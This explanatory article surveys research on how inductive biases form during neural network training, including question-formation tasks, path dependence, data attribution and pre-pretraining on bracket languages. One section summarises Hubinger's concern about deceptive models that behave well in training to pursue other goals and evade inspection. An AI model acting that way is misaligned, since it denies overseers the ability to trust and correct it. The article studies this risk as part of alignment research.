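# Using data attribution and unlearning to study how inductive biases develop during training

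## What is an inductive bias, and how could one watch it develop?

An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some rules over others that fit its training data equally well. Every learner needs one, because many rules fit any finite set of examples, and those rules give different answers in cases the examples don't cover. In a neural network, some of this preference comes from the network's design, and some develops from the data during training. Researchers hope to use two sets of techniques, data attribution and unlearning, to trace the preferences that develop during training back to the examples that produced them.

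"Preference" here describes the network's outputs and doesn't imply a wish. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates inductive bias with an invented word. A learner hears that a blue triangle is a "blick". A learner that favours rules about shape will take "blick" to mean a triangle, while one that favours rules about colour will take it to mean a blue object. The example supports both readings, so the difference has to come from the learner.

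### Two rules for forming a question

McCoy and colleagues studied inductive bias with a small grammar task that many researchers have since reused. A network receives an English statement and must turn it into a yes-or-no question. At least two rules work for simple statements. The network can move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") to the front of the sentence, or it can move the main clause's auxiliary verb there. The first-auxiliary rule, which linguists call linear, requires only the order of the words. The main-auxiliary rule, which they call hierarchical, depends on grammatical structure, because the network has to separate the subject from the rest of the sentence to tell which auxiliary belongs to the main clause.

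| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The zebra does chuckle. | Does the zebra chuckle? | Does the zebra chuckle? |
| Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

The rules give the same result for the shorter statement. The subject of the longer one contains a relative clause, "that don't dance", which has its own auxiliary, so only the main-auxiliary rule gives grammatical English.

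McCoy and colleagues kept questions of this longer kind out of training, which made the training set ambiguous, meaning that two or more rules fit it equally well. Each input ended with a marker indicating whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question. The network practiced copying statements with a relative clause in the subject but never saw one turned into a question. After training, the researchers gave it held-out statements of that kind and looked at the first word of each output. For the zebra statement, "do" points to the main-auxiliary rule and "don't" to the first-auxiliary rule.

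They scored only the first word because most networks made unrelated mistakes later on, such as cutting the sentence short or confusing similar words. For most networks, the first word was one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a score near zero means the network was consistently using the first-auxiliary rule. A high score is weaker evidence, because a network can pick the right auxiliary without carrying out the whole rule. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) puts the typical accuracy on complete sentences in earlier work at 0%.

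Testing a network on new sentences of the same kinds as those in the training set cannot reveal the preference, because both rules give the right answers. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) trained networks on an ambiguous set for about 7,500 steps, and accuracy on the familiar kinds of sentence generally reached 100% within the first 500 steps and stayed there. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the same point about AI safety in general in *You Are What You Eat*, noting that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs.

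### Where the preference comes from

A network computes its outputs with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on some batch of training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training repeats a small correction many times, each time moving the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

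$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t, B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch of examples at that step, $\nabla L$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the correction.

Each part of this formula can tilt a network towards one rule or another. The architecture (how the network's parts connect and what each computes) determines what a given set of weights will do. The initial weights $\theta_0$, usually random, determine where training starts. The optimiser turns gradients into changes of the weights, and the optimisers used in practice are more elaborate than the one above. The data enters through the batches. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, also lists the curriculum, the way software splits text into units, regularisation (pressure during training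 against certain solutions, such as very large weights) and the settings under which the finished model runs. Nobody has a general method for predicting the combined result. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), people who choose an architecture or training method for a particular dataset still rely largely on trial and error.

Researchers differ on whether data belongs in this list. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence what a network ends up doing. Mueller and Linzen also count what a model learned in earlier training. The two definitions are compatible if "the data" means only the data for the new task. Language models go through pretraining, a long first phase in which they learn to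 predict upcoming or missing words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase of further training on a particular task. When fine-tuning on questions begins, the network no longer has the pretraining text, only the weights that the text shaped. Those are its initial weights for the new task, so they are a property of the learner.

Architectural bias is the part of the preference that comes from the network's design and exists before training. Learned bias is a preference acquired from earlier training that changes what the network learns from later examples. Random initial weights and the optimiser fit neither description, which is one reason McCoy and colleagues trained each architecture from 100 different sets of initial weights before comparing the architectures.

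Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, illustrate the contrast. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports that transformers trained only on the question exercise overwhelmingly used the first-auxiliary rule. Mueller and Linzen cite later work in which certain pretrained transformers, including T5 and BART, used the main-auxiliary rule after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples. The natural explanation is that pretraining had changed what the models learned from those examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the general claim that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one that starts from scratch.

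### Why a learned bias acts as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability that one gives to a hypothesis before seeing new evidence. Write $M$ for the main-auxiliary rule, $F$ for the first-auxiliary rule and $D$ for the training set. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between them after training:

$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(F\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid F)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(F)}$$

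Both rules predict an ambiguous training set equally well, so $P(D\mid M)/P(D\mid F)$ equals 1 and the odds do not change, however many ambiguous examples the learner sees. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares inductive biases to priors because they determine which of several models that perform equally well training will produce. In a pretrained network, the pretraining text has helped set the odds.

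When the later data does favour one rule, the prior affects how much of that data the network needs. Bencomo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network with specially prepared initial weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary initial weights needed roughly 20,000. The special weights came from meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find a good starting point for the next one. Ordinary pretraining is not designed to do this, so one should not expect it to produce a gap of that size.

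This can happen without the network performing any Bayesian calculation. The gradient depends on the current weights as well as on the examples, so the same sentence will change two differently pretrained networks in different ways. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for an input) that represents a recognisable property of the input. Suppose one of the networks already has a feature for the main clause's verb. A small change to its weights may then be enough to connect this feature to the output. A network without the feature would have to build it first, and in the meantime the first-auxiliary rule may already have reduced the loss.

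There is some evidence for this account. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who measured how easily a feature could be extracted from a model at the start of fine-tuning. Combined with an analysis of the fine-tuning data, this measurement was more informative about the fine-tuned model's performance than a search for the feature at the end would have been.

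The comparison with a prior is limited because the order of the examples does not affect the calculation above, but it may affect a neural network. Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the order and chance details of training, rather than only on the data and architecture. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two extremes. When path dependence is low, similar training runs produce similar models, and one can reason about priors and evidence without following the details of training. When it is high, one has to know which features formed first, because an early feature can make a later one with the same function unnecessary.

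In the question exercise, McCoy and colleagues trained one architecture repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which set both the initial weights and the order of the examples. The share of held-out questions that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, so a single run would have been a poor guide to the architecture's inductive bias.

### Following a bias through training

To follow a preference as it develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training. Saphra recommends three published collections: Pythia (a family of language models in several sizes), MultiBERTs and Mistral. A comment under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes a Stanford release of five runs of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with different random seeds and 600 checkpoints. Researchers can use the release to check whether a development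 recurs from run to run.

Researchers can also look inside each checkpoint for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Much of the work on training concerns the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads are components of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head predicts B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attaches a record of the previous word to each word. The induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current word and copies the word at that position. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describe the earlier-layer heads as forming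 first during training.

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* describes induction heads as appearing abruptly during the training of essentially all transformer language models. That regularity is some evidence of low path dependence, at least for this circuit. The essay calls the wider aim of understanding when and why particular features of a model emerge, including which properties of the data caused them, "training process transparency".

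For inductive biases, the proposal has three steps. The first is to measure a preference at successive pretraining checkpoints. One cannot read the preference directly from the saved weights, so one fine-tunes a copy of each checkpoint on the same ambiguous training set and tests every copy on the same held-out questions. If copies of later checkpoints choose the main-auxiliary rule more often, the bias has grown during pretraining.

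Comparing the probabilities that a language model gives to the two possible questions takes less compute because it requires no fine-tuning, but the results are easier to misread. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) cites earlier evidence that a model can give the grammatical question a higher probability because of statistics about short runs of words. The wrong question "Are the children who talking are sleeping?" contains the unusual pair "who talking", and a model could give it a lower probability for that reason alone, even if it had learned nothing about clauses. The researchers therefore compared more candidate sentences than earlier work had.

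The next step is to find the training data that changed the model's preference from one checkpoint to another. Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. One approach uses influence functions, which are formulas for the effect of giving one example slightly more or less weight in training. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, from the documentation of the attribution toolkit quanda, describes these methods as a way to find the examples responsible for a model's decisions. Their results are still estimates, and an example with a high score may only resemble the examples that caused the behaviour.

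The last step is therefore to change the data and see whether the preference changes too. In a retraining test, researchers train again without the suspected examples, or with more of them, and measure the difference. Unlearning updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on chosen data, which lets researchers study the effect of removal without a full second training run. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* ran the retraining test on Pythia models, with induction heads among its targets, and found that removing a small share of high-scoring examples hindered the formation of the chosen heads, while removing random examples did not. If the preference survives the removal, the result is harder to interpret, because the attribution may have been wrong or other training examples may have produced the same preference.

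Nobody yet knows how much of a large model's history this procedure could recover. UK AISI asks whether researchers could reconstruct a model's internally acquired goals from its checkpoints, gradients and training data, and says it is aware of no prior work on this question.

*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* uses the phrase "training-time interpretability" to mean designing networks whose internal workings are easy to read, for example by allowing only a few units to be active at once or by adding a loss term that rewards simple representations. Tracing a bias to its data requires no such changes, and researchers can attempt it on any network for which they have the checkpoints and training data.

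## Why study the training run instead of the finished model?

Most research into the inner workings of neural networks examines the weights at the end of training. Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned), defended this practice on the podcast AXRP in 2023. He saw the core of the field as understanding a single checkpoint, even if that took a lot of work, and thought that researchers could then explain training with little extra effort. His example was his research on grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then learns an exact method. Once he understood the final network, he said, what happened during training "just fell out".

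The order makes sense, because knowing the final algorithm tells a researcher what to look for in earlier checkpoints. Nanda allowed for one possible exception, a structure that helps early in training, loses its use when a better algorithm replaces it, and stays in the network anyway. He knew of no concrete example, but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

### Leftovers and side effects

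Saphra's essay in The Gradient makes this exception the main argument for studying training. She compares such leftovers to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. Other structures may be side effects that never had a function. Some may depend on earlier structures, as a complex eye depends on light sensing, and some may compete, as when an animal with a strong sense of smell loses sharp vision. A researcher who sees only the final network can easily confuse these histories.

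Image classifiers provide the kind of example Nanda was missing. Some of their neurons respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. Preventing these neurons from developing during training improves performance, as Saphra explains in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), even though their responses make them seem necessary. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that identified the neurons as a remnant of early training.

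Researchers often check whether a component matters by switching it off in the finished network. Saphra considers this insufficient because the component may interact with many others, in which case the damage doesn't reveal its function, and because the altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training. She suggests also checking when the component formed during training, since a structure responsible for an ability should appear together with it. Timing alone can't establish a cause either, and she accepts that causal claims require interventions. She also accepts that simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, don't require studying training.

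Her own research shows what checkpoints can add. She and her coauthors fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds and found clusters of models that generalised differently. They suspected that the runs were trapped in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The final models were also consistent with one cluster just containing slower runs. The checkpoints were evidence against this, because models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to that cluster as training went on, although some other models moved to the better one.

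### Suppressing a structure while it forms

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, went further and intervened during training. They trained BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. One might link verbs to their objects, for example, and another adjectives to nouns. The researchers measured this syntactic attention by choosing the best head for each relation and counting how often it picked out the right word.

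A separate test, BLiMP, measured grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score about 0.5.

In ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss roughly 20,000 to 30,000 steps in. The grammar score then jumped. But across 25 finished BERT models, published with different seeds, the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with either the loss or the grammar score.

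To test for a causal link, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \beta\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma_{ij}$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ measures the strongest attention between words $i$ and $j$ in any head. A positive $\beta$ penalises syntactic attention, a negative one rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

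| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Permanently penalizing syntactic attention lowered the grammar score and removed its sudden rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The averages support a weaker claim, since a score of 0.67 is still well above chance, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve the final grammar score and made the loss much worse. The early penalty produced a small but statistically significant improvement in loss and no significant change in grammar,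 and its advantages were no longer statistically significant with longer training.

The results also depended on when the researchers lifted the penalty. Under the penalty, the loss also fell suddenly, at about step 6,000, when the model appeared to be learning another strategy that relied more on distant words than on grammatical neighbours. When the researchers lifted the penalty well before this point, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. Lifting it during the change produced the worst models on every average measure. Lifting it later did less damage, but the usual spike in syntactic attention never came. The pattern held when they gave every model the same 50,000 steps of ordinary training after the penalty ended.

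A few thousand steps of different early training changed what the network later learned from ordinary training. Chen and colleagues compare early syntactic attention to a prior that is too strong. The experiment has two limits as evidence about learned bias. As they concede, the penalty may have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention. The experiment also changed the loss but not the training text, so it cannot identify which sentences normally produce syntactic attention.

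### Models that could hide what they have learned

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has a different reason for watching training. He worries about deceptive models, which would behave well in training only as a means to some other goal. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* he sets out eight levels of understanding, from the easiest to the hardest:

| How much must researchers understand? | Finished model | Training process | Tools that still work when training optimises against them |
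|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parts of the model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The whole model, if it isn't deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | (merged with 7) | 7 | 8 |

Level 2 depends on level 1, because nobody can explain how a network changed without understanding it at at least one point in training. Hubinger's view is compatible with Nanda's until level 7, where Hubinger suspects that researchers can understand a deceptive model only by understanding how it was trained. Such a model could adopt a general policy of acting as intended until something very unusual happens, and inspection might then find no plan to deceive. If researchers understood training well enough, they could see the planning as it developed.

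This is an intuition with no experiment to support it. It gives a reason to think that fully understanding training would be enough, but it doesn't show that every method of inspecting the finished model must fail. Hubinger also proposes looking for a precursor, such as planning far ahead, before any deception exists. That works only if deception cannot arise without the precursor. Early work on the training process has been modest. For example, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023) describes an experiment on recording gradients in toy language models.

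Nanda has since lowered his expectations for level 1. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it can test on today's models. Introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with him, Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda favours a portfolio of methods, including probes, which he calls simple and boring but effective. His change of mind concerns how completely anyone can understand a network. It weakens the hope that a finished analysis will also explain how training shaped the model, but it equally weakens the prospects for Hubinger's higher levels, which depend on the same kind of understanding.

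The individual run also matters more when path dependence is high. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger weighs the evidence for high and low path dependence to assess whether inductive biases favour a deceptive model or an aligned one, since both would behave identically in training. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites copies of BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail with the same settings. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, where the network reaches the exact method whatever it did before. It also includes a comparison in which gradient descent reached particular solutions with similar probabilities to randomly sampling weights and keeping only the samples that performed well.

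Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and stressed that the extremes lie on a continuum. If he is right, researchers could learn much by comparing finished models trained on different datasets, without tracing each model's training history. The BERT experiment gives some support to low path dependence, because syntactic attention appeared at a consistent time across ordinary seeds. It also gives some support to high path dependence, because a deliberate intervention at the right moment had lasting effects.

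### From data to internal structure

To align a model, meaning to make it try to do what people want, developers fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour or train it on human judgements of its answers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that nearly all such methods work by changing the data that the model effectively learns from. The data influences the model's internal structure, which in turn determines how it behaves in new situations. Developers control the data and care about the behaviour, but they understand little of what happens in between.

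The paper uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning, to show how this can go wrong even when the data specifies the right behaviour. Suppose that one region of possible weights, $S$, contains a simple but slightly wrong solution, and another region, $C$, contains a complex and correct one. After $n$ examples, leaving out smaller terms, the odds between them are

$$\log\frac{p(S)}{p(C)} \approx (\lambda_C-\lambda_S)\log n-(\ell_S-\ell_C)\,n$$

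where $\ell$ is the average loss of each solution and $\lambda$ its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Simple solutions occupy broader basins and have a lower $\lambda$. The first term favours the simple solution and the second favours the correct one. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the correct solution wins eventually, but the simple one can lead for a long time. With invented values of 10 for the difference in complexity and 0.01 for the difference in loss, it leads until about 9,100 examples.

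If the training set is ambiguous, both solutions have the same loss and the second term disappears. The preference for the simple solution then grows with every example, because each rule corresponds to a region of weights. The complex rule requires more precise settings, so a shrinking share of its region fits the data as examples accumulate. If we instead applied Bayes' rule to two fixed rules, ambiguous examples would leave the odds unchanged.

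The theory describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent need not behave the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging case, in which small transformers learning linear regression first approached a simpler solution that generalised and later settled on a more complex one that memorised the data. The theory predicts this order, but the task was small and artificial.

The paper answers two objections. The first is that trial and error is enough, since machine learning has advanced with little theory. The paper replies that steam engines also began with tinkering, but accidents at higher pressures and temperatures made a theory of heat necessary. This comparison makes the need for theory plausible, though it doesn't show which theory AI will need. The second objection is that the problem is too hard. The paper points to the interpretable features researchers have already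 found in large models, but concedes that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress in research on training by what researchers can do. They should first be able to predict a property of a model from its training setup, then correct a run that is heading toward an undesirable result, and finally design a training procedure that produces the properties they want. Researchers can already predict the loss fairly accurately from a model's size and the compute available, but they predict most other properties less well.

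Memorisation is one of the areas where this research is more advanced. Checkpoints from partway through a run are better predictors of what the final model will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are, but nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorise. The hypothesis in an earlier project was that models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods did, so a single negative result about training order deserves some caution.

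Designing training to produce desired properties is much further off. Suppose developers want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as employment statistics do. Matching the share of women in the training data to those statistics is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves the target. The paper's stated goal also varies, from procedures that produce desired properties "more reliably" in the abstract to ones that guarantee them in the conclusion.

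The paper also separates two questions that studies of data attribution often confuse. The first is how an example affects a model on average, across training runs with reshuffled data. The second is how the example affected one particular model, given the actual order of its training. The more path-dependent training is, the more the two answers can differ.

Like Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, Biderman and colleagues reply to people who think engineering is enough or theory is hopeless. They also reply to people who hope AI systems will do the research, arguing that faster experiments by an opaque process would still leave people without an explanation. The strongest practical objection comes from safety researchers who say that deployed models need protection now. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for quick fixes, but blame recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get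 around a model's safeguards) on the habit of correcting models only after training. They do not test that claim, and there is still only limited evidence that work on training dynamics makes large models safer.

Access is another obstacle. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers are even less often able to compare several training runs of a large model.

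## How does training data give a network new inductive biases?

Researchers can test how data affects inductive biases by training networks with the same architecture on different data, then checking which rule each one learns from the same ambiguous training set. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of data. They pretrained three models of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on each of four amounts of text from Wikipedia articles and books: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested RoBERTa-base, a published model whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words.

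### Detecting a feature and relying on it

Warstadt and colleagues built 20 classification tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "ing", and one surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". In the training set for this pair, a sentence contains "the" exactly when its main verb ends in "ing", so a classifier can rely on either feature. Each test sentence has only one of the two. "Cats who eat mice are purring" has the verb form, and "The cats who are eating mice purr" has "the".

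The linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers on the test sentences and the linguistic rule's answers. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favors neither. If a model gives both answers equally often, a score of 0.5 means its answers matched the linguistic rule's on 75% of the sentences.

A low score would reveal little about a model's preference if the model could not detect the linguistic feature. The researchers therefore fine-tuned every model on separate tasks in which only one feature predicted the answer, and they excluded models that failed from the corresponding comparisons. Most models did almost perfectly on most features. The exceptions were two grammatical features, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly.

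On fully ambiguous training sets, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent linguistic bias, and it still often used the surface rule. To compare the weaker models, the researchers replaced a small share of the fine-tuning examples with sentences that only the linguistic rule classified correctly.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
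|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully reached at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly winning at 0% |

In one task, a model could classify sentences by whether they contained an irregular past-tense verb or by whether they were in title case. RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating sentences out of 10,000 to adopt the grammatical rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words each needed 100.

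The models could therefore detect many grammatical features long before they favoured them. Finding a feature in a checkpoint does not show that the network has developed a bias towards it, and the data that produced the feature may differ from the data that made the network rely on it.

The exact threshold is less certain. Warstadt and colleagues matched model size to the amount of text, so both varied together. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web text that the smaller models lacked, and only one such model was tested. The preference also depended on which two features were compared. Most models favoured grammar over sentence length without any help, but strongly favoured capitalisation over grammar.

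The check for whether a model could detect a feature was pass/fail, so two models could both pass even if one found the feature much more easily. Lovering and colleagues, whose work Saphra cites, studied this difference in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), how easily a feature can be extracted after pretraining and the evidence in the fine-tuning data together predict how much the feature influences a model's decisions.

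This may explain the results in the table above. If more pretraining makes a grammatical feature easier to extract, fewer disambiguating sentences should be enough to make the model use it. The later paper, whose title states its finding, tested whether the same relationship holds when developers fine-tune a model by rewarding its outputs.

Researchers can also test a preference by putting ambiguous examples in a prompt, without changing any weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) compares two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models this way. On two datasets of paired texts, the older davinci tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions, tended to rely on meaning. The instruction data may have caused this difference, since it might have included similar tasks,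 but comparing two finished commercial models cannot isolate its effect.

### Which sentences favour the main-auxiliary rule?

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Mueller and Linzen found that pretraining on child-directed speech gave models a stronger bias towards hierarchical grammar than pretraining on standard text did. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis used McCoy and colleagues' question-formation task to look for the training sentences responsible for a hierarchical bias.

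Only the questions in that exercise have to be ambiguous, so the statements the network copies can have any structure. Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and made three versions of the training data: one with no statements to copy, one with only right-branching statements to copy, and one with only centre-embedded statements to copy. In a right-branching statement, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end. In a centre-embedded one, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", it interrupts the main clause.

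Six-layer transformers were trained from scratch with 50 random seeds for each version of the training data. Every network answered the familiar kinds of question perfectly. On the held-out questions, none of the networks trained without centre-embedded statements learned the main-auxiliary rule, while those that had copied only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured it.

Copying can teach grammar here because the network learns to predict every word of the sequence, including those in the statement it is about to copy. In a right-branching statement, the auxiliary comes straight after the subject, so the previous word is usually enough to predict whether the auxiliary should be singular or plural. In a centre-embedded statement, the network has to keep track of the main subject across a clause of varying length that has its own subject and verb. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree-like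 representation does this more efficiently than statistics about neighbouring words. A network with such a representation can also use it to find the main auxiliary in a question.

A second task gave similar results. The network had to put past-tense sentences into the present, choosing between "smile" and "smiles". It could make the verb agree with the subject or with the nearest noun, and the training sentences fit both rules. When 5% of them were centre-embedded, most networks scored below chance on new right-branching sentences where the rules gave different answers. As the share rose to 50%, most networks came to make the verb agree with the subject in both kinds of sentence.

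These experiments show that examples of one exercise can determine which rule a network learns from another. They do not show that an earlier preference survives into later training, because the copied statements and the questions appeared in the same training run. Earlier comparisons also seem to have depended on the length of training. On the original mixture of data, the network in every run went through a phase of applying the first-auxiliary rule to the held-out questions, and in some runs it later changed. Qin and colleagues cite work by Murty and colleagues that attributes the apparent linear bias of transformers to stopping training too early.

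### Why mixed data makes runs unstable

The original mixture also produced large swings in accuracy on the held-out questions, even though performance on familiar questions stayed stable. To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and calculated the average change from one to the next:

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t-\text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

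Here TV is total variation, $T$ is the set of tested checkpoints and $\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $t$. Training lasted 300,000 steps, or about 150 checkpoints. Total variation would be about 0.007 for a run that climbed steadily from 0% to 100%, and about 0.6 for a run that alternated between 20% and 80%.

The researchers then trained networks on five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. Every stable run ended with an accuracy near 0% or 100%, so it had settled on one of the two rules. When one kind of statement dominated, the networks usually settled on the corresponding rule. More balanced mixtures produced more unstable runs. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs settled on one rule and some on the other.

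Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the two rules. The questions cannot settle this competition because both rules answer them correctly, and the copied statements favour different ways of representing a sentence. This explanation fits the accuracy curves, but the researchers did not identify the two rules inside the networks or observe one replacing the other.

Path dependence varies with the training data. Different seeds tend to lead to the same rule when the training set is nearly uniform, but when the set is mixed, which rule the network learns can depend on the seed. In that case, an average over seeds may not match any individual network.

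Small amounts of data had large effects. Adding 1% of right-branching statements to an otherwise centre-embedded set made the main-auxiliary rule noticeably less likely. With 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements, the networks consistently used the first-auxiliary rule. Without that last 1% of centre-embedded statements, accuracy was about 25%, roughly what random guessing would give, and the networks no longer followed either rule. A few centre-embedded sentences had apparently helped the networks apply the first-auxiliary rule generally, although larger numbers of them favour the main-auxiliary rule.

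The researchers traced this to diversity, which they measured as the number of different grammatical structures in the copied statements. They varied this number while keeping the number of questions and the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 each. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. Between about five and 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the main-auxiliary rule. Networks that had copied only one structure applied the main-auxiliary rule to questions with that structure or a similar one, but guessed on questions with very different structures.

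These networks had a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks.

### Training on brackets before English

If structure in the data produces the bias, that structure may not have to come from English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on formal languages (sets of strings that follow an exact rule) and then on ordinary web text. They call the first phase pre-pretraining. They expected a formal language to help if it had a hierarchical structure and if transformers could learn its rule well enough to handle longer strings than those in training. They judged learnability by whether the language can be defined in C-RASP, a restricted programming language whose programs transformers can always carry out.

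| Formal language | Example | Hierarchical? | Definable in C-RASP? | Effect on later loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck: one kind of bracket | ((())) | Yes | Yes | Improved |
| k-Dyck: several kinds, properly nested | ([{}]) | Yes | No | Improved, second best |
| k-Shuffle Dyck: several kinds that may cross | ([{])} | Yes | Yes | Improved most |
| ww: a string followed by its copy | 123123 | No | No | No improvement |

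The main experiments trained a Pythia model with 160 million weights on about 665 million tokens of English (a token is a word or part of a word). The best treatment was 500 steps of training on k-Shuffle Dyck, a bracket language, or about 30 million tokens. Training on brackets for much longer made the model worse at English.

The researchers then tried a model with 1 billion weights. It reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens without the brackets, and the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total with them, which is 33% fewer. Each token of brackets replaced roughly 17 tokens of English.

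Several controls make it unlikely that this effect came from additional training alone. Training first on random strings led to a higher later loss than skipping the first phase. Both k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck worked better than an equivalent phase of additional English. Hu and colleagues also generated imitation strings that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples in k-Shuffle Dyck but did not follow its rule. These helped less than the real strings, though the ones that matched triples came closest.

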